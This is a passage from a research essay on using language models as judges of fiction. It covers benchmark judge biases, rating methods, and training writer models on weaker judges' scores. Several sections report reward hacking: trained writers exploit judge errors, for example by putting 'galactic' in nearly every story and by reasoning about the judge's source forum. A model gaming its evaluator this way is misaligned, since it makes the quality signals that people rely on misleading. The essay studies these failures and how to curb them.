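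The automatic judge rated the overwritten story much higher. It detected the overwriting, since it gave Gemini the win for avoiding verbosity and for avoiding poetic overload. But those two wins earned only three plus signs in total, while the overwritten story collected 28 on the other seven criteria. Giving the two criteria more weight would help with this part of the error. The judge also favored the overwritten story on coherence and following instructions, where the expert had found clear faults, and reweighting can't correct for faults the judge doesn't detect.

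Another example is weaker evidence, because the judge is applying a criterion that EQ-Bench designed for stories. A mother who is plainly venting asks for a text message, and the judge prefers a stiff, formal one, partly because it creates more "world and atmosphere", which is a poor reason to prefer a text message.

For Surge's own leaderboard, Hemingway-bench, screenwriters, poets, copyeditors and other experienced writers made more than 5,000 comparisons without knowing which model wrote what. They ranked Gemini 3 Flash first, followed by Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The prompts include business documents and everyday emails as well as fiction, so a different ranking on EQ-Bench would not alone show that either leaderboard was wrong about stories.

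Research by people who don't sell evaluation supports Surge's complaint, though it covers other judges and mostly older writers. Chakrabarty and colleagues also found that model judges disagreed with professional writers, and in an experiment by Ismayilzada and colleagues, the judges favoured a wide vocabulary. EQ-Bench's judge therefore quite plausibly rewards ornament more than good readers would, but the 43% figure is much less certain.

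### Replacing scores with comparisons

Lech Mazur's story benchmark has also changed its method. In the original version, each model wrote 500 stories of roughly 400 to 500 words, each required to include ten assigned elements, such as an object, a setting and a motivation. Seven language models graded every story on 16 questions, and the benchmark reported the average grade on a scale from 0 to 10. Epoch AI's *Lech Mazur Writing* keeps the last leaderboard from this version, which covers 50 models and dates from August 2025.

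Later versions drop the average grade. The judges instead compare two stories that had to include the same elements, and say which is better and by how much. The program corrects for the judges' measured tendency to favour the story in a particular position, then fits a Thurstone model, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. In its basic form, the model assumes that the apparent quality of a story by writer $i$ is $\mu_i$ plus normally distributed noise, so writer $i$ beats writer $j$ with probability

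$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_i-\mu_j}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of the noise in the difference and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The fitted $\mu_i$ are the ratings.

Comparison helps near the top of a scale because a judge that would give two excellent stories 9 out of 10 each must look for a difference between them. The elements the stories share also make them easier to compare. But if the judge can't detect the difference that matters, making it choose won't help and may make it more likely to rely on habit.

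The change also made progress harder to follow. The new ratings average zero across whichever models are in the pool, and, as Epoch AI points out, a model's rating can move without any change in its stories. Epoch stopped updating its copy because its index of AI capabilities needs scores on a fixed scale. Readers can see from an average of 9 out of 10 that a test has little room left to measure improvement, but they can't see this from relative ratings, which would be spread around zero whether the writers were all poor or all superb.

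### Judges trained on older writers

Part of the difficulty may be that new writing is unfamiliar to the judge, whatever its quality. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, tested this with mathematics and multiple-choice questions, where responses can be checked against an answer key. They sorted models into a weak group, which solved 17 to 26% of olympiad-style mathematics problems, and a strong group, which solved 42 to 50%. For each problem, they paired a correct and an incorrect response by the same model. They then trained judges on pairs from the weak group and tested them on pairs from both groups.

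There were nine judges, one for each combination of three underlying models and three training methods. On the mathematics problems, all nine were less accurate on the strong group's responses than on the weak group's, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points (3.6 on average). Judges trained on the strong group's responses did better on those responses in all nine cases, by 4.1 points on average, so more recent training data would have avoided much of the loss. Harder pairs therefore don't fully explain the drop, though a strong model's wrong answers are probably more convincing.

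The drop also affected a judge built on a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, which seems to be the same model as one of the strong writers. So a judge can go out of date without being a weaker solver than the models it judges. The drop was smaller in the opposite direction, and judges trained on strong responses remained fairly good at judging weak ones.

These losses are modest, but they cover only about one generation of models, in a field where responses are right or wrong. The losses could be larger for fiction, because style changes between generations and a judge may have learned to rely on style. The result applies more to specially trained judges, such as those in LitBench, than to the general chat model that EQ-Bench prompts.

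### Testing the judge itself

EQ-Bench's *Judgemark* tests creative-writing judges directly instead of inferring their limits from a leaderboard. In the original version, a candidate judge scores 19 texts by each of 19 models on 36 narrow criteria. The judge's final score is the average of four quantities, each rescaled to 0–1. Two are correlations between the judge's ranking or scores and outside ratings of the same writers, taken from EQ-Bench's emotional-intelligence test and Chatbot Arena. The other two, the standard deviation of the writers' scores and an F-statistic, measure how far apart the judge places the writers. The F-statistic compares the variation between writers with the variation among each writer's own texts.

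It is reasonable to test whether a judge can separate writers, but half of the result rewards separation even when the order is wrong. A judge that always favoured ornate prose could do well on that half. The outside ratings don't fully correct for this, because they measure emotional intelligence and general popularity, and a model can be an excellent assistant but still write dull fiction.

A judge can also have a high correlation over all 19 writers and still be useless for deciding which of the leading models writes best. Suppose a judge puts the lower 14 in perfect order, places the top five above them, and orders those five at random. Only 10 of the 171 possible pairs are within the top five, so Kendall's correlation (the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order) would still average 0.94. If the judge completely reversed the order of the top five, it would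 be 0.88.

Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, measured smaller differences under tighter control. For each of ten tasks, they listed five requirements and built a series of answers, each meeting all the requirements the previous one met and more, so they knew which answer was better and by how many requirements. They also made pairs that met the same requirements in different words, for which the right verdict was a tie. "Dark current" is the signal a light sensor gives in darkness, and the paper uses the term for a judge's preference between two empty or identical answers.

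Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest of the three judges, showed a lot of dark current, naming a winner in two-thirds of the comparisons where there was nothing to choose between. With pairs of equal quality, it always named a winner, and in 97% of the pairs it picked the same position after the order changed. When one answer met one more requirement than the other, it chose correctly 61% of the time, and its accuracy reached 75% only when the difference was four requirements. Qwen 2.5 32B showed no dark current and detected a difference of one requirement 94% of the time.

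The researchers then gave the Qwen judge a stricter prompt with an instruction to call a tie whenever the answers differed only in wording or style.

| Qwen 2.5 32B | Ordinary prompt | Stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Names a winner when quality is equal | 26% | 0% |
| Picks the better answer when it meets one more requirement | 94% | 50% |
| Calls a tie in those cases | 6% | 50% |
| Picks the better answer when it meets five more requirements | 100% | 100% |

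The stricter prompt removed the false preferences, but it also made the judge call ties where there was a real difference. Usami and colleagues conclude that "prompting moves the criterion, not the resolution". The criterion is how large a difference has to seem before the judge names a winner, and the resolution is how small a difference it can detect.

The experiment is too narrow to show that rewriting a judge's instructions can never raise its ceiling. It tested one change to one judge's prompt, meant to discourage verdicts, and didn't try a prompt that explained what to look for. The test also left little room for better resolution, since under the ordinary prompt the judge never chose the worse answer and missed a difference of one requirement only 6% of the time. The answers were artificial checklists, far simpler than a story, and no people judged them. The result does show that the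 number of ties depends heavily on the prompt's wording, so a rise in ties among the top writers would mean little unless the prompt had stayed the same.

### Ceiling or convergence

If the five best writers on a leaderboard tie, the judge may be unable to detect the differences between them, or they may have become equally good, which is plausible for models trained on much of the same text. Having the judge compare the same stories in reverse order won't show which is true, because its verdicts would often flip in either case.

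Equally good writers still produce both good and bad stories, so a better test is whether the judge agrees with expert writers about individual stories. The experts would choose the better story in each pair by the leading models, without knowing who wrote either one. If the models have converged and the judge still works, neither model will win more often overall, but the judge will agree with the experts' choices well over half the time. A judge at its ceiling will agree only about half the time. Around 100 pairs would be enough for 60% agreement to count as better than chance, but reliably detecting that level of agreement would take several hundred.

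How often the experts agree with each other shows how high the judge could have scored. If two experts agree on 75% of pairs and the judge agrees with them on 52%, the judge either fails to detect something they notice or weighs qualities differently. If the experts agree with each other only half the time, comparing the judge with them provides no information about the judge.

It would also help to rescore the same stories with a stronger judge. If the new judge separates writers that the old one ranked as equal, and the experts agree with the new order, the old judge had a ceiling. The experts are needed because a judge with different biases would also produce new gaps. EQ-Bench's move to its third version isn't such a test, because the prompts changed along with the scoring.

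Testing the judge with planted flaws requires fewer expert verdicts. A tester damages an excellent story in a known way, such as by adding a paragraph to the keeper's manual that explains his loneliness, or by cutting the line about the gull. The judge then compares the original with the damaged copy. If it can't reliably pick the original, it won't reliably reward writers for avoiding that flaw either. If it can, but still rates the leading writers equal, convergence becomes a more likely explanation, at least for the qualities the tester thought to damage. This method could still work after experts can no longer rank the stories, although a tester who doesn't fully understand a story may misjudge whether a change has made it worse.

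## Whether a weaker judge can train a stronger writer

Training is a harder test of a judge than ranking, because the stories change in response to its verdicts. Several teams have trained writing models on another model's verdicts. In most of the successful runs, the judge was the stronger model, at least at the start.

*POLARIS* (Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues, 2026) trained a writer with 9 billion parameters on scores from Google's Gemini 3 Flash. *Writer-R1* (Zhao, Zu and colleagues, 2026) used a judge several times larger than its writers, and *Writing-RL* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) used Alibaba's Qwen-Plus. Both covered many kinds of writing besides fiction. *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models* (Wei, Lu and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to write Chinese greetings, which call for some invention but aren't stories. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward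 Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) instead used a judge smaller than its writer. It rewarded a writer of 35 billion parameters with the 8-billion-parameter judge that Fein and colleagues had trained on forum votes.

| Training run | Writer | Judge | Judge compared with writer at the start | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rajendhran and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemini 3 Flash | stronger | Two raters favoured the trained writer over the original, 67.5% to 32.5% |
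| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen3-4B and 8B | Qwen3-32B | stronger | Four experts' average scores rose from 0.55 to 0.71 (4B) and from 0.59 to 0.74 (8B) |
| Wei and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | an unnamed large model | probably stronger | Experts rated 95% of common greetings excellent, up from 58% |
| Lei and colleagues | three models, 7B to 14B | Qwen-Plus | roughly level | Creative-writing scores rose by 3 to 5 points out of 100 |
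| Motwani and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | a frozen copy of the writer | equal | People preferred the trained writer 70.5% of the time |
| Ye and Benton, judge without help | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | equal | Gained 3 of a possible 39 points, then declined |
| Raychev and colleagues | Qwen3, 0.6B to 8B | Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | smaller, equal and larger | Larger writers and larger judges both led to higher ratings |
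| Baldo and colleagues, judge without help | Qwen3.5, 35B | Llama 8B | smaller | Benchmark score peaked at 58.9, then fell to 54.8 |

Of the five runs that clearly improved the writer, two used a judge stronger than the writer, and the run on greetings probably did too. In the other two, Motwani and colleagues used a copy of the untrained writer as the judge, and Qwen-Plus was about as good as the writers it trained. Papers that propose a training method mostly report runs that worked, so the table is weak evidence of how often each arrangement fails.

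A writer may overtake a judge that started out stronger. After training, Rajendhran and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash compare stories by many models, including its own. It ranked the 9-billion-parameter writer above Gemini 3 Flash by 41 Elo points on EQ-Bench's prompts and by 84 on prompts made from published short stories. But the writer had just been trained for 160 steps to match Gemini 3 Flash's preferences. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which took no part in the training, gave the writer 70.3 out of 100 on the EQ-Bench prompts and gave each of the four leading commercial models, including Gemini 3 Flash, at least 73.8. On the other set of prompts, GPT-5.4 used the criteria from the training and gave the writer a slightly higher score than it gave Gemini 3 Flash. It is therefore unclear whether the writer surpassed its judge.

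The writer also learned some of the judge's mistakes. Early models trained on the positive criteria produced purple prose, so the team added a penalty for overwrought language. The two human raters still found the final writer's prose heavy and full of jargon in places, and noticed contradictory details.

Lei and colleagues come closest to showing that a weaker judge can improve a stronger writer. Their judge, Qwen-Plus, scored 77.6 for its own texts on WritingBench, a test of general writing. The 7-billion-parameter writer scored 83.7 after learning to imitate good examples, and reinforcement learning with Qwen-Plus's judgments raised its score to 87.2. In creative writing, an 8-billion-parameter writer started less than a point ahead of the judge and improved from 77.7 to 82.7.

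Stronger models helped with this training, because the judge compared each new text with a reference text, and the references included work by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. But the 7-billion-parameter writer still reached 86.8 on WritingBench when the researchers used only the untrained writer's own texts as references. Training on the judge's verdicts therefore seems to have improved a writer that was already ahead of the judge. The evidence that the writer was ahead is weaker. WritingBench's scores come from a model trained to grade for it, and the writers had learned from WritingBench's own training texts. Qwen-Plus also scored higher than any of the writers, before or after training, on a third test, which used long texts. In comparisons on 100 prompts, people favoured the trained writers over models trained only by imitation, but they did not compare the writers with Qwen-Plus.

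After training, Zhao and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter writer scored higher than its judge on the literature part of WritingBench, 0.84 to 0.79. This comparison has a different problem, because the writer received a list of grading criteria with each prompt and the judge apparently did not when it took the test as a writer.

### Judge size and writer size

Raychev and colleagues provide the most systematic evidence on size, because they varied the sizes of the writer and the judge separately within one model family. Their 32-billion-parameter reference model labelled about 21,800 pairs of LitBench stories, and the smaller judges learned from these labels rather than the forum's votes. Each judge trained a writer for about 460 steps. At each step, it chose between two new stories for each of 192 prompts. Every ten steps, the researchers collected the writer's stories for a fixed set of prompts.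 The reference model compared these stories, and the researchers used its verdicts to give each stage of each run an Elo rating on a common scale.

The table shows the highest-rated runs with judges that answered A or B directly. These usually trained better writers than judges that reasoned first.

| Writer | Judge | Average of the five best ratings | Best rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 4B | 1645 | 1736 |
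| 4B | 14B | 1630 | 1719 |
| 4B | 8B | 1513 | 1549 |
| 4B | 4B | 1467 | 1488 |

The best run paired an 8-billion-parameter writer with a judge half its size. It scored 15 points higher than the run that paired a 4-billion-parameter writer with a 14-billion-parameter judge. That lead means winning about 52% of comparisons, so the two are practically tied. Compared with using 4-billion-parameter models for both roles, doubling the writer's size added 178 points, and using the 14-billion-parameter judge added 163.

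The researchers also fitted a formula to all 16 combinations they ran with both kinds of judge. For judges that answer directly, it gives 176 points each time the writer doubles in size and 136 each time the judge does. These figures summarize the runs but would be risky to use as predictions, because the formula has six fitted coefficients for 16 runs, each combination ran only once, and the individual steps vary a lot. For example, with a 4-billion-parameter writer, going from a 4- to an 8-billion-parameter judge added 46 points, and going from 8 to 14 billion added 117.

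In the first row of the table, a writer trained with a judge half its size was still rated above a writer of the judge's size. This gives some support to the view that judging is easier than writing. But a rating after training includes any lead the larger writer had before training, so it doesn't show how much the small judge contributed. The other rows fit this view less well. If judging took much less skill than writing, a judge of the writer's own size should have been enough, yet a larger one led to better stories. Raychev and colleagues warn that parameter counts alone can't show which task is harder.

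The experiment also gives some evidence on whether stronger writers learn to exploit a judge's errors sooner. Gao and colleagues had compared two sizes of writer and found no sign of this. But with a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before answering, the 8-billion-parameter writer reached its best rating around step 130 and then declined. The 4-billion-parameter writer peaked around step 320, and the two smaller ones peaked near the end of the run. With a judge that answered directly, the largest writer was still close to its best at step 450. So a stronger writer may well exploit a weak judge sooner, but whether the judge reasons before answering seems to matter at least as much as the difference in size.

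The small judge's verdicts also remained useful after the writer had moved some way from its starting model, at least by the reference model's standard. In preference optimization, a coefficient called $\beta$ (unrelated to the one in the overoptimization formulas) controls how closely the writer must stay to that starting model. The highest rating rose from under 400 with the tightest limit to over 1,100 with the loosest. If the judge's errors became harmful soon after the writer left its starting point, as a strongly pessimistic view would predict, a tight limit should have produced the best stories.

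The main weakness of the experiment is that the reference model both provided labels for training the judges and rated the writers those judges trained. High ratings may therefore partly reflect preferences that the writers picked up from the reference model through the judges. With a 4-billion-parameter writer and a judge of the same size, the best rating was 961 when the judge had learned from the reference model's labels and 476 when it had not, a gap that corresponds to winning 94% of comparisons. The small judges in the table are therefore closer to compressed copies of a large judge than to weak judges working alone.

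The stories also give reason for doubt. In the run with a 4-billion-parameter writer and judge, 94% of the stories had the same opening line when the rating was highest. A reader would notice this after two or three stories. The reference model compared stories for one prompt at a time, so it could not detect that stories for other prompts opened with the same line.

Raychev and colleagues made one check with an outside judge, the much larger Qwen3-235B, which compared writers trained by direct judges with writers trained by reasoning judges. This tests whether the ratings predict another model's choices, though it doesn't test the results on judge size. Based on rating gaps of 135 and 269 points, the direct judges' writers should have won about 69% of comparisons in one setting and 82% in the other, but they won 17 of 40 and 25 of 40. The total, 42 of 80, is too close to half to favor either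 group. If those gaps can shrink this much under another model from the same family, the 163-point gap between large and small judges might shrink too.

### When the judge is no better than the writer

Ye and Benton used Qwen3-8B as both writer and judge. The 39-point improvement in their experiment came from training directly on the scores of the expert, Claude Opus 4.1, which took roughly 100,000 graded stories. Beyond that point the stories became too alike and the researchers stopped the run early, so even the expert's scores were evidently not safe to train on indefinitely.

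When Qwen3-8B was the judge and used the expert's grading instructions, the writer recovered only 8% of that improvement, and its stories began to get worse within a few hundred steps. Ye and Benton tried several ways of passing the expert's judgment on to the weaker judge.

| How the judge learned from the expert | Stories graded by the expert | Share of the 39 points recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | only those used to find the best stopping point | 8% |
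| Grading instructions written by the expert | about 3,000 in total | up to 35% |
| Training on the expert's critiques, small amount | 3,000 at first, 1,500 per update | about 80% |
| Training on the expert's critiques, large amount | 20,000 at first, 10,000 per update | 100% |

For the second row, Opus wrote 20 detailed rubrics to bring the weaker judge's scores closer to its own, each after reading ten stories along with both models' critiques of them. The researchers kept the three rubrics whose scores best matched the expert's on 800 test stories and averaged their results. They then trained the writer and had the expert grade 100 new stories after every 50 steps. When the expert's scores fell clearly, they collected new critiques and wrote new rubrics. Nearly all of the improvement came from the first set of rubrics. Later rubrics, based on stories the writer had produced in training,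 barely helped, even though the judge still agreed with the expert to some extent.

Putting a few complete examples of the expert's grading in the judge's prompt worked worse than rubrics when the same examples were used for every story. Using separate examples for each writing prompt recovered about 35% and required around 5,000 expert grades.

Changing the judge's parameters worked much better. The judge learned to reproduce the expert's whole response, including the critique and the final score, and received new examples from the writer's latest stories every few hundred steps. Training on critiques alone worked just as well as training on critiques and scores with the same amount of data. Training on scores alone failed. Even when that judge received as many graded stories as in the largest critique run, the writer's true quality began to fall within 200 steps after every update.

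This comparison doesn't fully isolate the value of the critiques, because the score-only judge also produced a number directly, while the others wrote an assessment first. The score-only judge did learn from its updates. Each one brought its scores much closer to the expert's on the writer's current stories, but the agreement then fell sharply as the writer changed.

Ye and Benton also tested whether the judge had to keep changing along with the writer. They froze judges from different stages of the critique training and used each to train a new writer. The second and third judges recovered the full 39 points, but the first, which had learned only from the untrained writer's stories, did not. All of them agreed with the expert about equally well on the untrained writer's stories, so testing them on those stories would not have revealed this difference. A fixed judge can apparently be good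 enough if it has seen examples of what the writer will later produce, but the researchers had to train a writer first to get those examples.

These results fit the view that a judge's training matters more than its strength. An 8-billion-parameter model was nearly useless for guiding a writer before it learned from the critiques, but afterward it judged stories well enough to bring the writer to the level reached using the expert's own scores. However, a much stronger model supplied everything the judge learned, and the writer was no stronger than the judge at the start.

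The unaided judge did better in Ye and Benton's other experiment, in which Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for AI safety research and graded them itself. The unaided judge recovered 39% of an 18-point gap, and adding rubrics did not help. More capable models may be better judges of their own work, but research plans and short stories are too different for a fair comparison. The researchers ran each method only once or twice, and in both experiments repeated runs with the same data could differ noticeably.

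### What agreement with the expert predicts

Ye and Benton used a measure called advantage correlation to predict whether a judge would be useful without doing a full training run. A story's advantage is its score minus the average score of the writer's stories for the same prompt. Advantage correlation is the correlation between the judge's advantages and the expert's for each prompt, averaged over prompts. It is the $r$ in the best-of-$n$ formula, which requires the correlation to be measured among one writer's stories.

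A short derivation shows why it should matter. Let $\pi(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the writer produces story $y$ for prompt $x$, and let $R(x,y)$ be the expert's score. If one training step changes the probabilities by $\Delta\pi$, the average expert score changes by

$$\Delta J = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_y \Delta\pi(y \mid x)\,R(x,y)\Big]$$

Suppose that training changes each story's probability in proportion to the judge's advantage $A_{\text{judge}}$, with a small step size $\eta$:

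$$\Delta\pi(y \mid x) \approx \eta\,\pi(y \mid x)\,A_{\text{judge}}(x,y)$$

Substituting this into the first equation gives

$$\Delta J \approx \eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_{\text{judge}}(x,y)\,R(x,y)\big] = \eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_{\text{judge}}(x,y)\,A_{\text{expert}}(x,y)\big]$$

The second step holds because the judge's advantages average zero for every prompt, so subtracting the expert's average score from $R$ changes nothing. This is the covariance rule for unseen merits, with the expert's score as the quality. If the judge's and the expert's advantages are positively correlated on each prompt, a small step of training on the judge's scores should improve the stories, even if the correlation is weak.

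An invented example shows why this works and how it can stop working. Suppose the writer is equally likely to produce any of four stories about the lighthouse keeper.

| Story | Judge's score | Expert's score |
|---|---|---|
| An incoherent draft | 60 | 50 |
| The manual for the machine | 70 | 80 |
| A storm scene with a moral at the end | 80 | 60 |
| The keeper's memories | 90 | 70 |

The judge's average score is 75, so its advantages are −15, −5, 5 and 15. The expert's average is 65, which gives −15, 15, −5 and 5. The correlation between them is 0.4, and training on the judge's scores will at first raise the expert's average, mostly because the incoherent draft, which both scored lowest, disappears. But the judge wrongly scores the manual, the best of the four, below the other two stories. The manual therefore has a negative advantage and becomes rarer from the first step. Once the incoherent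 draft is gone, the correlation among the remaining three stories is −0.5, and more training on the same scores makes the writer worse.

Ye and Benton found that the correlation falls during training, and faster for judges that are easier to exploit. Among rubrics written in the same way, those with a higher initial correlation usually led to better stories, so the measure is useful for choosing between similar judges. But predictions based on it were too optimistic. They almost always showed the expert's scores rising, even while the actual scores were falling.

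They suggest that bad changes can happen much more suddenly than good ones. A writer improves gradually but can quickly become incoherent or start producing overly long stories. The derivation can't capture this because it assumes that each story's probability changes separately and by a small amount. In practice, changing the model's parameters affects the probabilities of all its stories at once, including kinds it had never produced before.

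The measure requires grades from an expert who is better than the writer, so it can't be calculated when no such expert exists. Even with an expert, estimating the correlation cleanly took on the order of 1,000 graded stories.

### What writers exploit in a judge of fiction

Baldo and colleagues show most clearly what happens when a large writer trains on a small judge's scores. Their judge had learned only from people's votes, not from a stronger model. The writer trained for 200 steps on LitBench's prompts, producing 16 stories for each of 32 prompts at every step. The researchers tracked quality with EQ-Bench's creative-writing test, graded by GLM 5.2, a large model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

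The judge's scores rose throughout training, while the benchmark score peaked at 58.9 out of 100 and ended at 54.8. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt was about. The writer had also learned something about where the judge's preferences came from. It writes out its reasoning before each story, and the share of those passages that mentioned the forum r/WritingPrompts rose from 1% to 59%, although the judge scored only the stories.

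The team responded by adding penalties as new faults appeared. Every five steps, GLM 5.2 read 32 of the writer's stories, each marked by whether the judge had scored it above or below average for its prompt. GLM 5.2 looked for faults that the judge seemed to be rewarding and could add one new penalty to a list. A smaller model checked every later story against the list, and each fault it found reduced the reward by half a point. The program removed a penalty if the faults behind it no longer appeared.

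GLM 5.2 proposed 15 different penalties for fiction over the 200 steps. One of the first was for dialogue that sounds profound but goes in circles. Others were for stakes that grow until the planet's fate depends on the hero's, sentimental epilogues that restate the theme, and opponents who abandon their position after one short speech. One from step 135 penalized stories in which a stranger arrives to explain that the act the hero feels guilty about secretly saved many lives. Most of these are exaggerated versions of things that win votes on a forum for short, surprising stories.

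Three times in the first 45 steps, GLM 5.2 also proposed a penalty for stories that were far too long, some of them over 2,500 words. Fein and colleagues had corrected the judge's training data for length, but the forum's stories are mostly short, and the correction apparently didn't stop the judge from rewarding much longer ones.

With the penalties, the benchmark score peaked at 62.1 and ended at 60.5, nearly six points higher than without them, even though the judge's own scores were lower. This suggests that a weak judge can be useful for longer if something else catches the faults it rewards. In this case, the researchers used a stronger model, GLM 5.2, to write the penalties because it was large and capable, and a model of the writer's own size only for the simpler task of applying them.

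GLM 5.2 also graded the benchmark, so part of the improvement may come from the writer learning to avoid the faults that GLM 5.2 detects. In the same paper's parallel experiment on counselling conversations, two other models regraded the results and confirmed the improvement. No other models regraded the fiction results, and no people read the stories.

Some of the penalties are meant to stop bad imitations of a device, but they might also discourage stories that use it well. One is for including system logs, ledger pages or protocol entries, which count as padding. A model that applied it strictly might penalise the keeper's manual, which consists of instructions. Another is for repeating a line from the prompt as a refrain, which a good writer might do on purpose.

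For counselling, the team also tried to repair the judge. They added about 15,000 pairs to the 30,000 it had learned from. Each new pair contrasted a good reply with one that showed a known fault. They then trained a new writer on the repaired judge's scores. Quality again rose and then fell, and most of the faults were new. The repaired judge was right on 78.6% of its test pairs and the original on 78.5%, so static accuracy revealed neither the old faults nor the new ones.

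This appears to contradict Ye and Benton, whose judges became much more reliable after learning from the writer's later stories. The results may differ because the judges were trained differently. Baldo and colleagues updated their judge once, using pairs of replies with one marked as better. Ye and Benton's judges learned from full critiques by a stronger model, and the ones that worked had seen at least two rounds of critiques. Ye and Benton's score-only judge also received repeated updates but failed after every one, which suggests that updates alone are not enough.

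### A missing experiment

None of these experiments shows what a weaker judge can do for a stronger writer without a stronger model's help. Baldo and colleagues' run without penalties comes closest, but a language model measured the decline. Human readers might have disliked the stories well before step 200, or might not have minded the galactic settings.

A proper test would first establish that the judge's model is weaker than the writer model. Expert human writers would compare stories by the two models, without knowing which model wrote which, and would have to clearly prefer the writer model's. The judge would then learn only from people's votes, edits or critiques, with no labels, rubrics or reference stories from a stronger model. The researchers would also need to decide when to stop training the writer model without looking at the experts' verdicts, either by fixing the number of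 steps in advance or by using a rule based only on the judge's scores.

Experts would then compare stories from several stages of training with stories the writer produced before training. The researchers would need two more runs to interpret the result. One would train the same writer with a judge known to be stronger, to show how much improvement was possible. The other would use the weak judge to train a weaker writer. If the weak judge improved the weaker writer but not the stronger one, the likely reason would be that it couldn't judge the stronger writer's work well enough. If it improved neither, that would suggest it was a bad judge even of weaker writing.

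The training would be cheap. Rajendhran and colleagues spent just under $500 on computing and judging for each of their 9-billion-parameter models. Paying the readers would be expensive, because they would have to make a few hundred comparisons at each stage. They would also have to read a batch of stories from the same stage together, because readers who compare only two stories for one prompt can't notice that nearly all the others begin with the same line.

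## Whether writing a critique first makes the judge better

A judge that answers A or B directly has to choose as soon as it has read both stories. Many experimenters instead use critique-then-judge, in which the judge writes an assessment before giving its verdict. A small judge that has to comment on the keeper's manual may at least mention the gull, which may lead it to consider why a machine would need one.

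Writing a critique first could raise the best performance a judge can reach in two ways. It directs the judge to specifics. Ye and Benton, for instance, used a grading prompt that calls for a critique citing details and examples before a score. It also adds computation. A language model does a roughly fixed amount of work for each token, and each new token can draw on the earlier ones, so a 300-word critique gives the model several hundred extra steps and a place to record intermediate results.

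Writing a critique first can also make the judge worse. Some merits, such as vivid imagery or a clear structure, are easy to put into words, and a judge that has just listed them may vote for the story with the longer list. The critique can also turn a judge away from the right story, or make it more certain of a wrong choice by supplying a fluent justification.

Suppose a judge is right on a share $q$ of pairs without a critique, and that writing one reverses its verdict on a share $c$ of all pairs. If a fraction $h$ of those reversals are corrections, its accuracy becomes

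$$q + c(2h-1)$$

so the critique helps only if more than half of the reversals are corrections. This is harder to achieve for a good judge. If critiques reversed verdicts at random, 45% of the reversals would be corrections for a judge that was right 55% of the time, but only 22% for a judge that was right 78% of the time.

Writing a critique first can also hide a judge's slight preference for one text. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied judges that score texts from 1 to 9. Such a judge gives each possible score a probability, and averaging the scores by probability can show small differences between texts. If one story has a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, and another has 80% and 20%, their averages are 7.4 and 7.2. After writing a critique, the judge may be almost certain of a 7 for both, and the difference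 disappears. In tests on general chatbot answers, explanations narrowed the spread of probabilities across scores, and judges that used average scores did better without explanations in 30 of 40 comparisons. But when the judge had to name the better of two texts, an explanation usually helped, especially with smaller models. The models tested all date from 2024 or earlier.

### Accuracy on fixed pairs

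Fein and colleagues trained two kinds of judge to choose between pairs of LitBench stories. One answered directly and agreed with the forum's votes on 78% of pairs. The other learned from GPT-4.1's rationales to write its own before giving a verdict. It agreed with the votes on 72% of pairs, and using larger models raised this only to 74%. The researchers suggest that explicit reasoning adds noise when a model judges stories.

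The source of the reasoning may matter more. The small judges learned to reason from GPT-4.1, which agreed with the votes on only 70% of pairs, a lower rate than the judges would have reached without reasoning. When Raychev and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter judge to copy the reasoning of a 32-billion-parameter model, its agreement with their reference model rose from 60.0% to only 64.7%. Rewarding the judge for correct verdicts and letting it find its own way of reasoning raised agreement to 83.2%.

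LitBench doesn't show whether untrained judges, meaning ordinary chat models, are more accurate when they explain their verdicts first, because all of them did. Their accuracy was 14.8 points higher when the explanation discussed the plot, but most other features had little to do with accuracy.

The large apparent benefit of reasoning in *Beyond Correctness* comes from a single model. The paper's headline comparison on its benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, is 52.7% for standard reward models against 81.8% for reward models that reason, but the 81.8% is that one model's score on English texts only. The other two reasoning models scored 56.8% and 62.5% in English, while a standard reward model built on Mistral 7B scored 62.6%. On fiction alone, the Mistral model beat both of them, with 62.9% against 57.4% and 58.6%.

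Of the three reasoning models, one was excellent and two were ordinary. Two of the three have about 7 billion parameters but scored 25 points apart, so something other than reasoning must explain much of the difference. The standard models' average may also be wrong, because two unrelated models have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error. Among 14 chat models that weren't trained as judges, reasoning ability and accuracy were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.08). OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, scored 48.1% in English, while Doubao 1.5 Pro, which doesn't reason first, scored 68.7%.

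A fairer test keeps the model the same. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* tested Qwen3-32B on 263 pairs from WritingPreferenceBench, showing each pair in both orders, with thinking mode off and then with it on. Accuracy rose from 61.6% to 63.9% with thinking, a difference that chance could easily produce. The share of pairs whose verdict depended on the order also rose, from 16.0% to 21.3%. These figures imply that the judge was right in both orders on 141 pairs without thinking and 140 with it. Thinking reduced the number of pairs it got wrong in both orders from 80 to 67, but mostly replaced those errors with verdicts that changed with the order.

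| Comparison | Direct verdict | Reasoning first | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fein and colleagues, trained judges | 78% | 72% | The reasoning judges copied GPT-4.1's rationales |
| *Beyond Correctness*, reward models, English | 46.8%, 46.8%, 53.1%, 62.6% | 56.8%, 62.5%, 81.8% | The models and their training |
| *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, one prompted model | 61.6% | 63.9% | Nothing |

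The effect of writing a critique first looks smaller the more closely matched the two judges are. *How LLMs See Creativity* (2026) similarly found that turning reasoning on did not bring models' creativity ratings of pictures meaningfully closer to people's.

### Reasoning judges in training

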